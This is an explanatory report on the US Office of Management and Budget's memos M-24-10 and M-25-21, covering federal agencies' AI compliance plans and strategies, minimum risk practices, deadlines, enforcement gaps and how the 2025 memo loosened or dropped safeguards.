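# Federal agency AI compliance plans and AI strategies required by the US Office of Management and Budget

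## What the plans and strategies are, and the law behind them

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that directs how federal agencies manage themselves and spend money. Since 2024 it has required agencies to publish documents about their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Every agency must publish a compliance plan, which explains how it will follow OMB's rules on AI. The 24 largest departments and agencies must also publish an AI strategy, which explains how they will remove barriers to responsible AI use and get better at adopting it. Officials call these 24 the CFO Act agencies because the Chief Financial Officers Act lists them.

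OMB sets its rules in memos, which are numbered instructions from its director to the heads of agencies. It issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, under President Biden. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB rescinded that memo and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The emphasis moved from managing risk towards removing barriers, but both memos require compliance plans and AI strategies.

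### Whom the memos bind, and what they leave out

The memos apply to nearly the whole executive branch, including departments, the military services, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. Earlier executive orders on AI had left out the independent regulators. The memos do not apply to the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, or government-owned laboratories run by contractors.

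The definition of AI is broad too. In M-25-21 OMB wrote that no system is too simple to qualify, and it included systems that work under human oversight. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside. Most of the exclusions, though, turn on what an agency is doing with the AI:

- AI that forms part of a national security system is out. Other policies govern it, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.
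- So is an agency's regulation of private AI.
- An agency may examine an AI product because its maker is the target of an investigation. The memos do not apply to that examination, but they do apply if the agency runs the same product to assess somebody else.
- Tests and standards that an agency develops for general use are out.
- Basic and applied research is out, unless it aims at a particular application for the agency.

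The memos cover intelligence agencies but exempt them from the yearly list of AI uses and from the minimum practices, which are safeguards such as testing and impact assessment for AI with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The Defense Department must apply the minimum practices outside its national security systems but need not list its AI uses one by one. The plans and strategies contain little about AI in targeting or espionage because OMB never asked agencies to cover it.

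### Two documents with different jobs

Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who leads its adoption of AI and oversees its compliance with the memo. The agency may give the title to an official who already has another job, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. CFO Act agencies must also have an AI governance board of senior officials. The deputy secretary chairs the board, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. An agency's use case inventory is its yearly public list of the ways it uses AI, and is separate from its compliance plan and AI strategy.

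An agency must submit its compliance plan to OMB and post it on the agency's website. The plan must explain how the agency will comply with the memo in force and how it will update any AI principles it already has. An agency that does not use AI covered by the memo, and does not expect to, may instead publish a written statement saying so. Plans are due within 180 days of a memo or any update to it, and every two years after that until 2036.

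The strategy is a longer and looser document. In M-25-21, OMB asked each CFO Act agency to name the current and planned uses of AI that matter most to its mission, and to plan for infrastructure, data, research, staff and future purchases. OMB also asked each agency to assess its AI maturity, meaning its capacity to adopt AI successfully, manage the risks and comply with the rules. The Defense Department does not have to name its most important uses, and any agency may leave out information that it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither memo sets a date for renewing a published strategy.

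Compliance plans and strategies overlap a good deal, since a strategy also has to deal with risk. But a reader can check a compliance plan against the memo line by line, while a strategy consists mostly of goals the agency chose for itself.

### What Congress requires, and what a president can drop

Only the compliance plan is required by statute. The *AI in Government Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020) requires OMB to issue a memo on agency use of AI within 270 days, update it within two years, and keep updating it every two years for ten years. Section 104(c) gives each agency head 180 days from the memo or an update to either submit a plan to OMB and post it online, or state in writing that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB cites sections 104(c) and (d) in both memos as the source of this requirement.

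The memos follow the statute only loosely. Section 104(d) requires OMB's director to update the memo every two years, and each update sets a new 180-day deadline for agencies. OMB separately requires agencies to publish every two years. If OMB were late with an update, agencies would still owe a new plan under the memo but not under the statute as worded. The exemptions also differ. Congress excused agencies that use no AI, while OMB excuses those that use no *covered* AI. An agency that uses AI only for basic research could therefore post the short statement under the memo, though the statute, read literally, would still require a plan.

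The due date for the next update is also unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, catalogues 94 federal AI requirements in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and gives the date as 3 April 2027, with further updates until 2037. GAO counts from M-25-21, but OMB's own end year of 2036 fits a count from M-24-10.

The law requires OMB to maintain a memo and agencies to publish plans, so a president could not lawfully end either practice without a new act of Congress. Congress also specified what the memo must contain: policies for buying and using AI, including who is responsible; ways to remove barriers while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security; best practices against discriminatory effects; and a template for the plans.

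Almost everything else, including the strategies, the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards and the minimum practices, is policy that OMB can withdraw with another memo. Congress asked OMB to identify the responsibilities of officials who manage AI, but it did not create a post for them. It also asked for "best practices", whereas OMB wrote binding safeguards. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that had called for Chief AI Officers. OMB kept the officers, the boards and the strategies, though it could have dropped them. A president can also weaken the plans without changing the statute, because a plan only has to match OMB's memo, and a new memo could require less.

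A second law, the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, requires the use case inventories. It appears alongside the 2020 act in the U.S. Code, under *Responsibility of Director*. For five years, OMB must require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and publish it as far as is practicable. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole act. Unless Congress renews the requirement, it will expire in early 2028, and the inventories will then depend on a 2020 executive order and OMB's memos.

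The same act requires OMB to ensure that contracts for AI protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and to brief three congressional committees on that work. It also required OMB to get four pilot projects started. It adds nothing about compliance plans or strategies.

### The deadlines

OMB stated most of the deadlines as a number of days from the date of the memo. Counting from 28 March 2024 and 3 April 2025 gives these dates:

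| Duty | Who owes it | Under M-24-10 | Under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency | 27 May 2024 | 2 June 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies | 27 May 2024 | 2 July 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency uses no covered AI | Every agency | 24 September 2024 | 30 September 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | 28 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
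| Write a generative AI policy and update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | Every agency | No deadline | 29 December 2025 |
| Have the minimum practices in place | Every agency outside the intelligence community | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Publish a use case inventory | Every agency except Defense and the intelligence agencies | Yearly | Yearly |

Some published accounts give other dates. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of how agencies carried out the 2024 memo, gives the first deadline for plans as 27 September in one passage and 24 September in another. The 180th day was Tuesday, 24 September 2024, which matches a report at the time by FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that agencies had until Tuesday. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in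 federal AI policy* gives the deadline for the minimum practices as 15 April 2026, which is twelve days too late. GAO's 2025 catalogue lists compliance plans as annual, but the memo requires them every two years.

The first strategies had an unlucky date. They fell due six days before OMB rescinded the memo that required them.

### An earlier attempt

OMB's 2024 memo followed an earlier request for agency AI plans. In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which told OMB to write a memo on regulating AI and told the agencies concerned to publish plans for following it. That memo was due in August 2019 and appeared in November 2020. Wang and colleagues report that 5 of the 40 agencies required to publish plans did so.

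That figure probably makes the agencies look more defiant than they were. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was supposed to decide which agencies the requirement covered, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the office had not communicated its decision. OMB's 2020 memo also excluded the government's own use of AI, so those plans concerned private AI and reveal little about how agencies would govern their own systems. Still, the record shows that the order to publish plans produced very little when nobody followed it up.

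The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days to issue a memo to agencies. That deadline passed on 23 September 2021, and OMB issued the memo, M-24-10, two and a half years later. The act required agencies to write plans consistent with the memo, so they could not carry out that duty until it came out. The act specifies no consequence for OMB missing the deadline.

### Who can make an agency comply

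Members of the public cannot enforce the memos, each of which states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty AI system may have a claim under some other law, but not under the memos. Neither of the two statutes gives private parties a right to sue over a missing plan or inventory. Each memo also provides that if a court blocks part of it, the rest stays in force.

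OMB has the most direct leverage over agencies. It receives their plans and inventories and has a say in every agency's budget request. Under M-25-21, OMB can ask for proof of the minimum practices in "periodic accountability reviews" or at any other time. Agencies must also report to OMB within 30 days whenever a Chief AI Officer grants or revokes a waiver, which is a written decision to exempt a particular AI use from one or more of the practices. But neither memo sets a penalty for a late, empty or missing plan. The only firm consequence is that an agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that does not meet the minimum practices. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or similar interests. The agency itself initially judges whether a system meets the practices.

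Congress can amend the statutes, summon officials and attach conditions to funding, but it gets little routine information about the plans. The 2022 act entitles its committees to briefings on AI contracts and the pilot projects. Agencies submit their compliance plans to OMB and post them on their websites, but no law requires anyone to report to Congress on whether the plans were published.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can examine an agency's records and report to its head and to Congress, but they cannot order the agency to change what it does. When Congress passed the 2022 act, it was still unclear whether they had the capacity to audit AI, and the act told the inspector general at Homeland Security to determine what training and investment the office needed. In 2024 OMB suggested that agencies consider giving inspectors general a seat on their governance boards.

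In its 2023 audit, GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found comprehensive information in only five. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that OMB issue its overdue memo with the template for agency plans required by statute. In May 2024, after OMB had issued M-24-10, GAO still considered that recommendation open because OMB had not supplied the template.

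GAO reported that by July 2025 agencies had carried out four of its 35 recommendations, but not the one about the template. OMB declined to meet with GAO for the 2025 review and did not respond to its request for comment on the draft.

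## The 2024 memo and the first compliance plans

M-24-10's minimum practices applied only to rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, so most federal AI never had to meet them. Whether a use was covered depended on how the agency classified it.

### How an agency classified a use

The memo classified AI as rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information, whether or not it involved a specific person or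 entity. A use of AI could be both.

OMB did not define "principal basis", so an official who read an AI risk score alongside a case file could plausibly call the score one of several inputs. To limit such arguments, OMB attached two lists of 14 purposes each and told agencies to presume that AI serving those purposes was covered. The safety list included controlling dams and electrical grids, driving vehicles and detecting weapons. The rights list included facial recognition by police, risk assessments of immigrants, screening of job applicants and detection of benefits fraud. Medical diagnosis was on both. The AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome for the presumption to apply, a lower standard than being a principal basis for it.

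A Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption by making a determination, a documented finding that a particular use did not meet the definition. The officer had to base the finding on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a summary and certify each year that the finding still held.

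Agencies' judgement could greatly change the share of AI uses placed in the two classes. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) initially put 33 percent of its 2024 uses in them, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at 20 percent, according to *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, an article from the Washington think tank New America.

### The minimum practices

Nine practices applied to both classes. Before using the AI, an agency had to:

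- complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data;
- test it in conditions as close as possible to those of real use;
- have someone who was not directly involved in developing it review the results.

While using the AI, the agency had to:

- monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety;
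- review its risks and repeat the testing at least once a year, and after any significant modification;
- reduce new risks as they appeared, and stop using the AI if they remained unacceptable;
- train the people who operated it;
- identify decisions that the AI must not make without extra human oversight;
- describe the AI to the public in plain language.

Much government AI comes from vendors who do not share their code or data. OMB let an agency without access to the source code test a product by querying it and observing the outputs. If the agency could not get the data after a reasonable effort, it had to get an adequate description from the vendor.

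Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. Before using it, an agency had to check whether the AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. It also had to consult affected communities. During use, it had to keep monitoring for discrimination, notify people when the AI led to a decision against them, offer them human review, and let people choose a human instead of the AI.

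OMB qualified the last two duties with "where practicable", and the opt-out had further exceptions. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out for AI used solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. So if an AI system wrongly flagged someone's benefits claim as fraudulent, the agency would normally have to notify that person and consider an appeal, but it would not have to let claimants opt out of the system.

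### The duty to stop, and the ways around it

From 1 December 2024, an agency had to stop using any rights- or safety-impacting AI that did not meet these practices until it complied. An agency had three ways to keep a system running without meeting all of them.

| Route | Who decided | Ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | Chief AI Officer | The use does not meet either definition | The minimum practices do not apply |
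| Waiver | Chief AI Officer | Compliance would increase overall risk to rights or safety, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Removes one or more practices, with no fixed end date |
| Extension | OMB | The agency cannot feasibly comply in time | Up to one more year, with no renewal |

OMB learned of determinations and waivers afterwards and did not have to approve them. To get an extension, however, an agency had to apply before 15 October 2024, justify the delay, describe its interim safeguards and submit a plan for meeting every practice.

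### What OMB asked the plans to contain

The memo specified little about the compliance plans, and OMB left the details to a template. In the Stanford study, Wang and colleagues reconstructed that template from wording that recurred across the published plans. One prompt, about barriers to responsible AI use, appeared word for word in 11 of them. The reconstruction has 18 items and may not match the original exactly.

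Six items concerned governance. Agencies had to explain how they would update internal policies, which offices sat on their AI governance body, what they expected the body to achieve, and whether it would consult outside experts. They also had to describe how they would collect AI uses for the inventory and decide which to leave out.

Seven items concern innovation: barriers to AI use, safeguards for generative AI, hiring, training, the sharing of code and data (two items), and the spread of good practice within the agency. In the last five, which concern risk, agencies had to explain how they classified uses, what criteria and procedures they had for waivers, how they would block or shut down non-compliant AI, and who would check that the minimum practices were in place. Nearly all the items are about procedures, and agencies did not have to list their AI uses in any of them.

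The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, responded with a fairly detailed procedure. OPM (2024) divided the life of an AI project into five phases: evaluating the opportunity, research and development, pilot, production and decommissioning. An advisory group would review the project at each phase, and the governance board had to approve it before a pilot could begin. Three officials, from the legal, privacy and diversity offices, would recommend to the Chief AI Officer whether the project was rights- or safety-impacting, and would revisit the question in each later phase.

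Some of OPM's controls were technical. Any new AI system on the agency's network would trigger an alert to the security team, which would notify senior officials if the system was missing from the inventory. If a system did not comply, OPM would shut it down immediately and suspend its authority to operate, the security approval that federal IT systems need.

Other answers were less detailed. OPM said it had added its own criteria for classifying AI but did not list them, although the template called for a list. It had not yet written criteria for waivers but promised to do so before granting any. Its internal guidance on generative AI was also unfinished.

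The State Department had more left to do. Ten weeks before the December deadline, its chief data and AI officer, Graviss (2024), wrote in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* that the department was still developing its guidance on managing the risks of rights- and safety-impacting AI. The plan uses nearly the same paragraph to answer two different prompts, but it also sets some firm rules. A person must review all generative AI output, whatever its audience, and anyone who has to shut down a non-compliant system needs an approved compliance plan before restarting it.

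### Three counts of the plans

Wang and colleagues made the widest search, covering 266 agencies and sub-agencies from an official directory. They looked for plans that were public by 20 October 2024 on agency websites, through Google and on AI.gov, the government's AI site. All 24 CFO Act agencies had published by then, 19 of them on time. The other five, the Departments of Justice, Education and Commerce, the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration, published within several weeks after the deadline.

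Of the 266 agencies, 55 had published either a plan (42) or a statement that they did not use covered AI (13). Another 173 were smaller agencies or bureaus that relied on a parent organisation's plan, and OMB had not specified whether they needed their own. Large independent agencies outside the CFO Act did worse. Six of the 11 had published, three of them on time. The study lists one of the other five, the National Archives, as having no published plan, yet it also cites the contents of its plan.

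FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* reported only 22 plans, mainly because its reporter searched within about a day of the deadline. The plans were also hard to find. OMB had told agencies to post their inventories at a standard web address but had set none for the plans, so agencies put some on inventory pages and others on policy or chief information officer pages. Four of the late agencies told the reporter their plans were coming soon. OMB would not comment on how many agencies had met the deadline.

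The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, searched later than the Stanford team but found fewer plans. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, published on 21 November, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) counted 31 plans from 50 agencies but did not name all 50. The list covers plans that were "readily found" and contains no statements of non-use. It includes the National Archives and every CFO Act agency except the Small Business Administration, whose plan the Stanford team had already found.

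The 31 plans represent 62 percent of the 50 agencies, although the article opens by claiming that only about half of agencies complied on 23 September, a day before the actual deadline. At least four of the plans came out late, so the 62 percent figure does not show how many agencies met the deadline. The Stanford count is the better measure for the largest agencies.

### What was in them

Wang and colleagues turned the template into 58 questions and scored each of the 42 plans on them. Thirty-seven plans mentioned an AI governance body. Twenty-eight (67 percent) identified barriers to responsible AI use, though only 22 described them. On generative AI, 25 agencies reported having internal guidance and 14 specified safeguards, but only nine (21 percent) explained how they were implementing them. The Social Security Administration, whose plan was among the more concrete, had blocked most of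 its staff from using outside generative AI services.

These scores measure what agencies wrote in their plans. OMB did not require a plan to answer every item, so an agency might have had safeguards that it left out. The researchers also could not assess whether the procedures worked.

Lack of money was a common barrier. Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded", and the 2025 budget requests support this. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that sought funding for the Chief AI Officer's office requested $270,000 on average. Of the 80 Chief AI Officers agencies had publicly named, 71 also held another post. After interviewing several of these officers, Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which following the rules crowds out actual leadership on AI.

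Tobin-Miyaji was harsher. The article welcomes agencies' wide adoption of a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but argues that many plans merely restated the memo and that almost none named a specific AI use. Three of its examples are:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), when asked what barriers it had identified, replied that it planned to set up a working group to identify them.
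- The Department of Energy, when asked how it would carry out the minimum practices, replied that a working group would facilitate them and that the department would confirm they were in place. It did not explain how.
- The Social Security Administration did not mention Insight, a tool that checks disability decisions for possible errors. Staff use its output when recommending whether to uphold or reverse a decision, and 20 percent of users in an inspector general's survey reported problems with its accuracy.

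The Social Security example is the weakest of these as a criticism of the plan. OMB required the plan and the inventory separately, and it wanted individual uses and their risks listed in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) covered determinations, extensions and waivers as part of the same yearly reporting. Tobin-Miyaji infers that Social Security either did not consider Insight rights-impacting or was obscuring it. A simpler explanation is that the template had no question about it, and Insight was already in the agency's public inventory, where EPIC found it. Tobin-Miyaji makes a similar accusation against the Department of Veterans Affairs, which later reported more rights- and safety-impacting uses than any other agency.

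However, referring readers to the inventories helps only if the inventories are good. In September 2024 readers had only the older ones, and GAO had recommended that 15 agencies update theirs to include required information. EPIC also criticised the inventories. Treasury's entry for a chatbot, for instance, named the software behind it but not its intended users. Agencies could at least have linked their plans to their inventories, but Social Security did not.

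The SEC and Energy examples are more convincing. The template had questions about barriers and about how agencies would validate the minimum practices, and neither agency said much about either. Some other plans were more specific. OPM described its network alerts, and the Department of Justice wrote that it would search procurement, privacy and IT records for AI that its offices had failed to report.

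### What the inventories showed in December

The 2024 inventories were due on 16 December, two weeks after the deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reported that 37 agencies had listed 1,757 uses, including 227 that were rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. The Justice Department had not yet published its inventory. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 41 agencies and 2,133 uses, including 351 that were rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. The Justice Department's 124 such uses account for the whole increase from 227 to 351.

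Veterans Affairs (145) and Justice together had more than three quarters of the 351 uses in the regulated classes. Twenty-five agencies listed none in those classes, including State, with 51 uses overall, and Interior, with 180. OPM listed two uses, both in the regulated classes. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory, with 271 uses, but put only four in those classes. Veterans Affairs runs a huge hospital system, which probably explains part of the difference between the two departments, but the totals are not enough to tell whether either one classified its uses correctly.

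OMB granted extensions for 206 rights- or safety-impacting uses, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a web page from the CIO Council, which brings together agencies' chief information officers. Agencies most often needed more time for practices such as independent evaluations, impact assessments and mitigating new risks.

Extensions were clearly common, but the share of these uses that received one is unknown. Dividing 206 by 227 gives about nine in ten, but the council did not state that all 206 were on the public list, and Justice's uses were still missing from it. Measured against the later total of 351, the share would be 59 percent. The inventories also include planned and retired uses, which would not have needed an extension. Martorana (2025), writing as federal chief information officer in *AI in Action*, said that OMB granted extensions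 "in select cases".

Martorana also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the rights- and safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out. These figures are consistent with the 206 extensions, because a system that lacked even one practice needed an extension or a waiver.

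The individual entries also had gaps. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* found that agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 of the 227 uses, although the memo allowed this. For at least 25, agencies reported that no documentation existed on the quality or intended use of the data behind the system. This is hard to reconcile with a completed impact assessment, for which the memo required at least a description from the vendor.

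Neither OMB's summary of the inventory nor the council's page includes a count of the systems that agencies shut down for noncompliance. The extensions could have run until December 2025, but OMB rescinded the memo that April.

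## The 2025 memo and what it changed

M-24-10 lost its political backing ten weeks before OMB withdrew it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which President Trump signed on 20 January, revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of other Biden orders. M-24-10 stayed in force because it also rested on two acts of Congress, but parts of it now referred to revoked orders, including Executive Order 14091, the source of its definitions of equity, algorithmic discrimination and underserved communities. Trump also told agency heads to end "radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion), while M-24-10 still required them to correct AI that decreased equity.

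Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and a companion memo on buying AI "as necessary" to fit a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Officials also had to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. If they found an obstacle to the new policy they could not remove at once, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

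The order did not specify which parts of M-24-10 to remove, and OMB replaced the whole memo instead of amending it. OMB sent M-25-21 to agencies on 3 April, ten days late, and released it to the public on 7 April, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025).

### A strategy written for the old memo

At least one agency had published a strategy before the deadline of 28 March 2025. In *USDA Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10*, Alvares (2024) had promised one from the Department of Agriculture (USDA) that autumn, and USDA published its *Fiscal Year 2025–2026 AI Strategy* in November 2024, four months early. USDA reviewed other agencies' AI strategies while writing its own, so others existed, though not necessarily in response to M-24-10.

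To assess its AI maturity, USDA ran a survey based on a model from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and received 110 responses. It also held workshops with more than 210 people. The strategy reports that participants mainly wanted clear rules and common training, but it gives no maturity score. One of the strategy's five goals was ethical, equitable and responsible use of AI. Under it, USDA planned to pay special attention to bias that might affect underserved communities, and to explore "bias bounties", in which users hunt for errors or bias in an AI model.

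USDA intended its first AI strategy to last two years. It has since replaced that strategy with an *AI Strategy for Fiscal Years 2026–2027*, whose introduction cites Trump's order as its guide instead of Biden's, which the first strategy had cited.

### What a strategy must contain

Both memos define an AI strategy in nearly the same words, so the emphasis on removing barriers in these strategies predates Trump's return. In M-25-21, OMB cut the time allowed for the strategy from 365 days to 180 and told agencies to use a template, but it changed less of the content.

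| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses | Current and planned uses with the most impact on mission or services | Same, plus impact on operations |
| AI maturity | Assessment and goals | Assessment, and a plan to reach the goals |
| Governance | Plans for the Chief AI Officer, board and inventory | No separate item |
| Infrastructure and innovation capacity | One plan for both | A plan for each |
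| Data | Part of infrastructure | Separate plan for access to good data and for tracing it |
| Research | Tools and capacity, in line with national research plans | Tools and capacity |
| Risk management | Plan for processes and infrastructure | Same, with security and privacy named |
| Workforce | Assessment of current staff and future needs, and a plan to hire and train | Plan to hire and train |
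| Equity | Plan to encourage diverse perspectives and check AI against equity and civil rights goals | Dropped |
| Investment | Priority areas for future spending | Plan to identify and track investment or purchases |

Tracing data means the ability to track and audit the datasets behind an AI system, which helps an agency find out why the system fails. The workforce item is weaker than before because an agency can now promise to hire AI specialists without publishing an estimate of how many it has or needs.

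### One category in place of two

M-25-21 merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, high-impact AI. A use belongs in it if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
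- people's ability to obtain critical government services;
- their health and safety;
- public safety or critical infrastructure;
- assets of strategic value, such as sensitive or classified information.

Most of the definition of high-impact AI comes from the two old definitions, although it omits the environment and voting. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. But OMB added a footnote explaining that AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, and still did not define "principal basis".

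OMB made larger changes to the list of purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is covered. The new list has 15 entries, down from 28 across the two old lists. Police facial recognition, immigration risk assessments, job screening, medical diagnosis and the detection of benefits fraud remain. Brookings noted that OMB had removed election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. OMB also removed the detection of emotions and deception, student monitoring, tenant screening, child custody recommendations and the control of industrial emissions. Some of these uses could still meet the definition, which mentions education and housing, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

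The trigger for the presumption also changed. Under M-24-10, AI only had to "control or significantly influence" a listed activity. M-25-21, read literally, applies the presumption only to AI that is already a principal basis for a decision. Suppose an immigration officer reads an AI risk score alongside a case file. If the score significantly influenced the outcome, M-24-10 required the agency to presume that the tool was covered and to document any finding to the contrary. Under M-25-21, the agency can decide that the score is merely one input, and the presumption doesn't apply. This change may matter more than the shorter list because it affects every purpose still on the list.

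### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, OMB now requires an agency to:

1. test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and benefits, its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it;
3. monitor the AI for harmful effects, with periodic human review where feasible;
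4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, and a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

OMB cut less than the drop from 15 practices to seven suggests, because it combined several of them. For example, independent review is now part of the impact assessment, which must include comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI. Combining the practices also extended the appeals requirement from rights-impacting AI to all high-impact AI.

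M-25-21 added two parts to the impact assessment, a cost analysis and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. The signature identifies who is answerable if the system goes wrong. The memo dropped M-24-10's ban on using AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, but it still forbids AI whose risks an agency cannot properly mitigate.

Monitoring became less demanding. Agencies now set their own schedule for reviews and fresh testing, where M-24-10 had required both at least yearly.

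### The duty to stop, and waivers

Agencies must still stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices, but M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026 to document that they had the new practices in place. A rule in force since December 2024 therefore effectively lapsed for a year. The new deadline is nominally stricter because OMB did not carry over the option of asking for an extension.

Both memos use the same waiver test. The Chief AI Officer still cannot delegate the decision, and the agency must still publish a summary.

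Two commentaries overstate what the 2025 memo changed. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls the 2025 waiver test broader, but the words it quotes, "unacceptable impediment", are in both memos. Brookings presents the publication of waivers as new, but M-24-10 already required it.

### What OMB loosened

A determination that a presumed high-impact use falls outside the rules no longer has to come from the Chief AI Officer. "An appropriate agency official" can now make one by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB no longer asks for a risk assessment. The Chief AI Officer must keep a central record of these determinations and can overrule one at any time. The agency must still publish a summary of each.

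M-25-21 is inconsistent about when OMB learns of these determinations. Under the main text, Chief AI Officers provide them "upon request", but a table at the end lists them, with waivers, among the items agencies report directly to OMB. The passage the table refers to covers only waivers, so the main text is probably the better guide. If so, OMB may not know that an agency has taken a system out of the high-impact category unless it asks or reads the agency's website. FedScoop reported in *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* that some agencies reclassified uses around the April 2026 deadline.

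M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices, including pilots that involve members of the public. M-24-10 had encouraged agencies to use pilots for the last stage of testing, but it exempted only evaluating a product before buying it and testing under controlled conditions. Under M-25-21, a pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", and the Chief AI Officer must certify and track it. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum length or number of participants, so an agency could run a fairly large pilot for a long time before anybody could show that it had broken the rule.

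Before the 2025 memo, agencies had to consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI, including how they planned to apply the safeguards. Now they only have to give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate. The memo still lists public hearings and requests for information as suggestions.

OMB moved decisions down the hierarchy more generally. Agency heads must allow trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk of an AI use, and OMB suggests choosing officials who are accountable for the programme's results. These officials are likely to understand the system well, but they have the most to gain from approving it. The governance boards no longer have to meet at least twice a year or include an official responsible for equity, though they must still include people responsible for civil rights and privacy.

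### What OMB dropped

The 2025 memo drops M-24-10's tests for unequal performance across demographic groups and its requirement to check whether rights-impacting AI could use other information as a proxy for a characteristic such as race. M-24-10 had also required agencies to stop using such AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

M-25-21 keeps parts of this. An agency's impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and document potential effects on civil rights, and the agency must monitor for possible violations of civil rights law. But it can do all of that without comparing error rates between groups.

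The 2025 memo also removed requirements to tell people about AI. Outside pilots, agencies no longer have to describe the AI in plain language, tell people that a service relies on it, notify them when it leads to a decision against them, or offer an opt-out. Someone who is refused a benefit may still have a right to appeal, but without notice they may not know that there was an AI system to challenge.

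M-25-21 also dropped a smaller reporting requirement for the Defense Department. Under M-24-10, the department had to publish yearly totals in place of an itemised inventory, including how many of its AI uses affected rights or safety and whether those uses complied with the minimum practices.

### The argument over the change

The Trump administration argued that bureaucracy had kept useful AI out of government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) criticises the "risk-averse approach" of the Biden years and recasts Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". It promises that accountability for AI will follow the existing process for government IT, with no new layers of approval. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, quoted in an accompanying White House statement (2025), blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy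 and outdated procurement processes". M-25-21 adds that safeguards should be proportionate to each use's expected risk.

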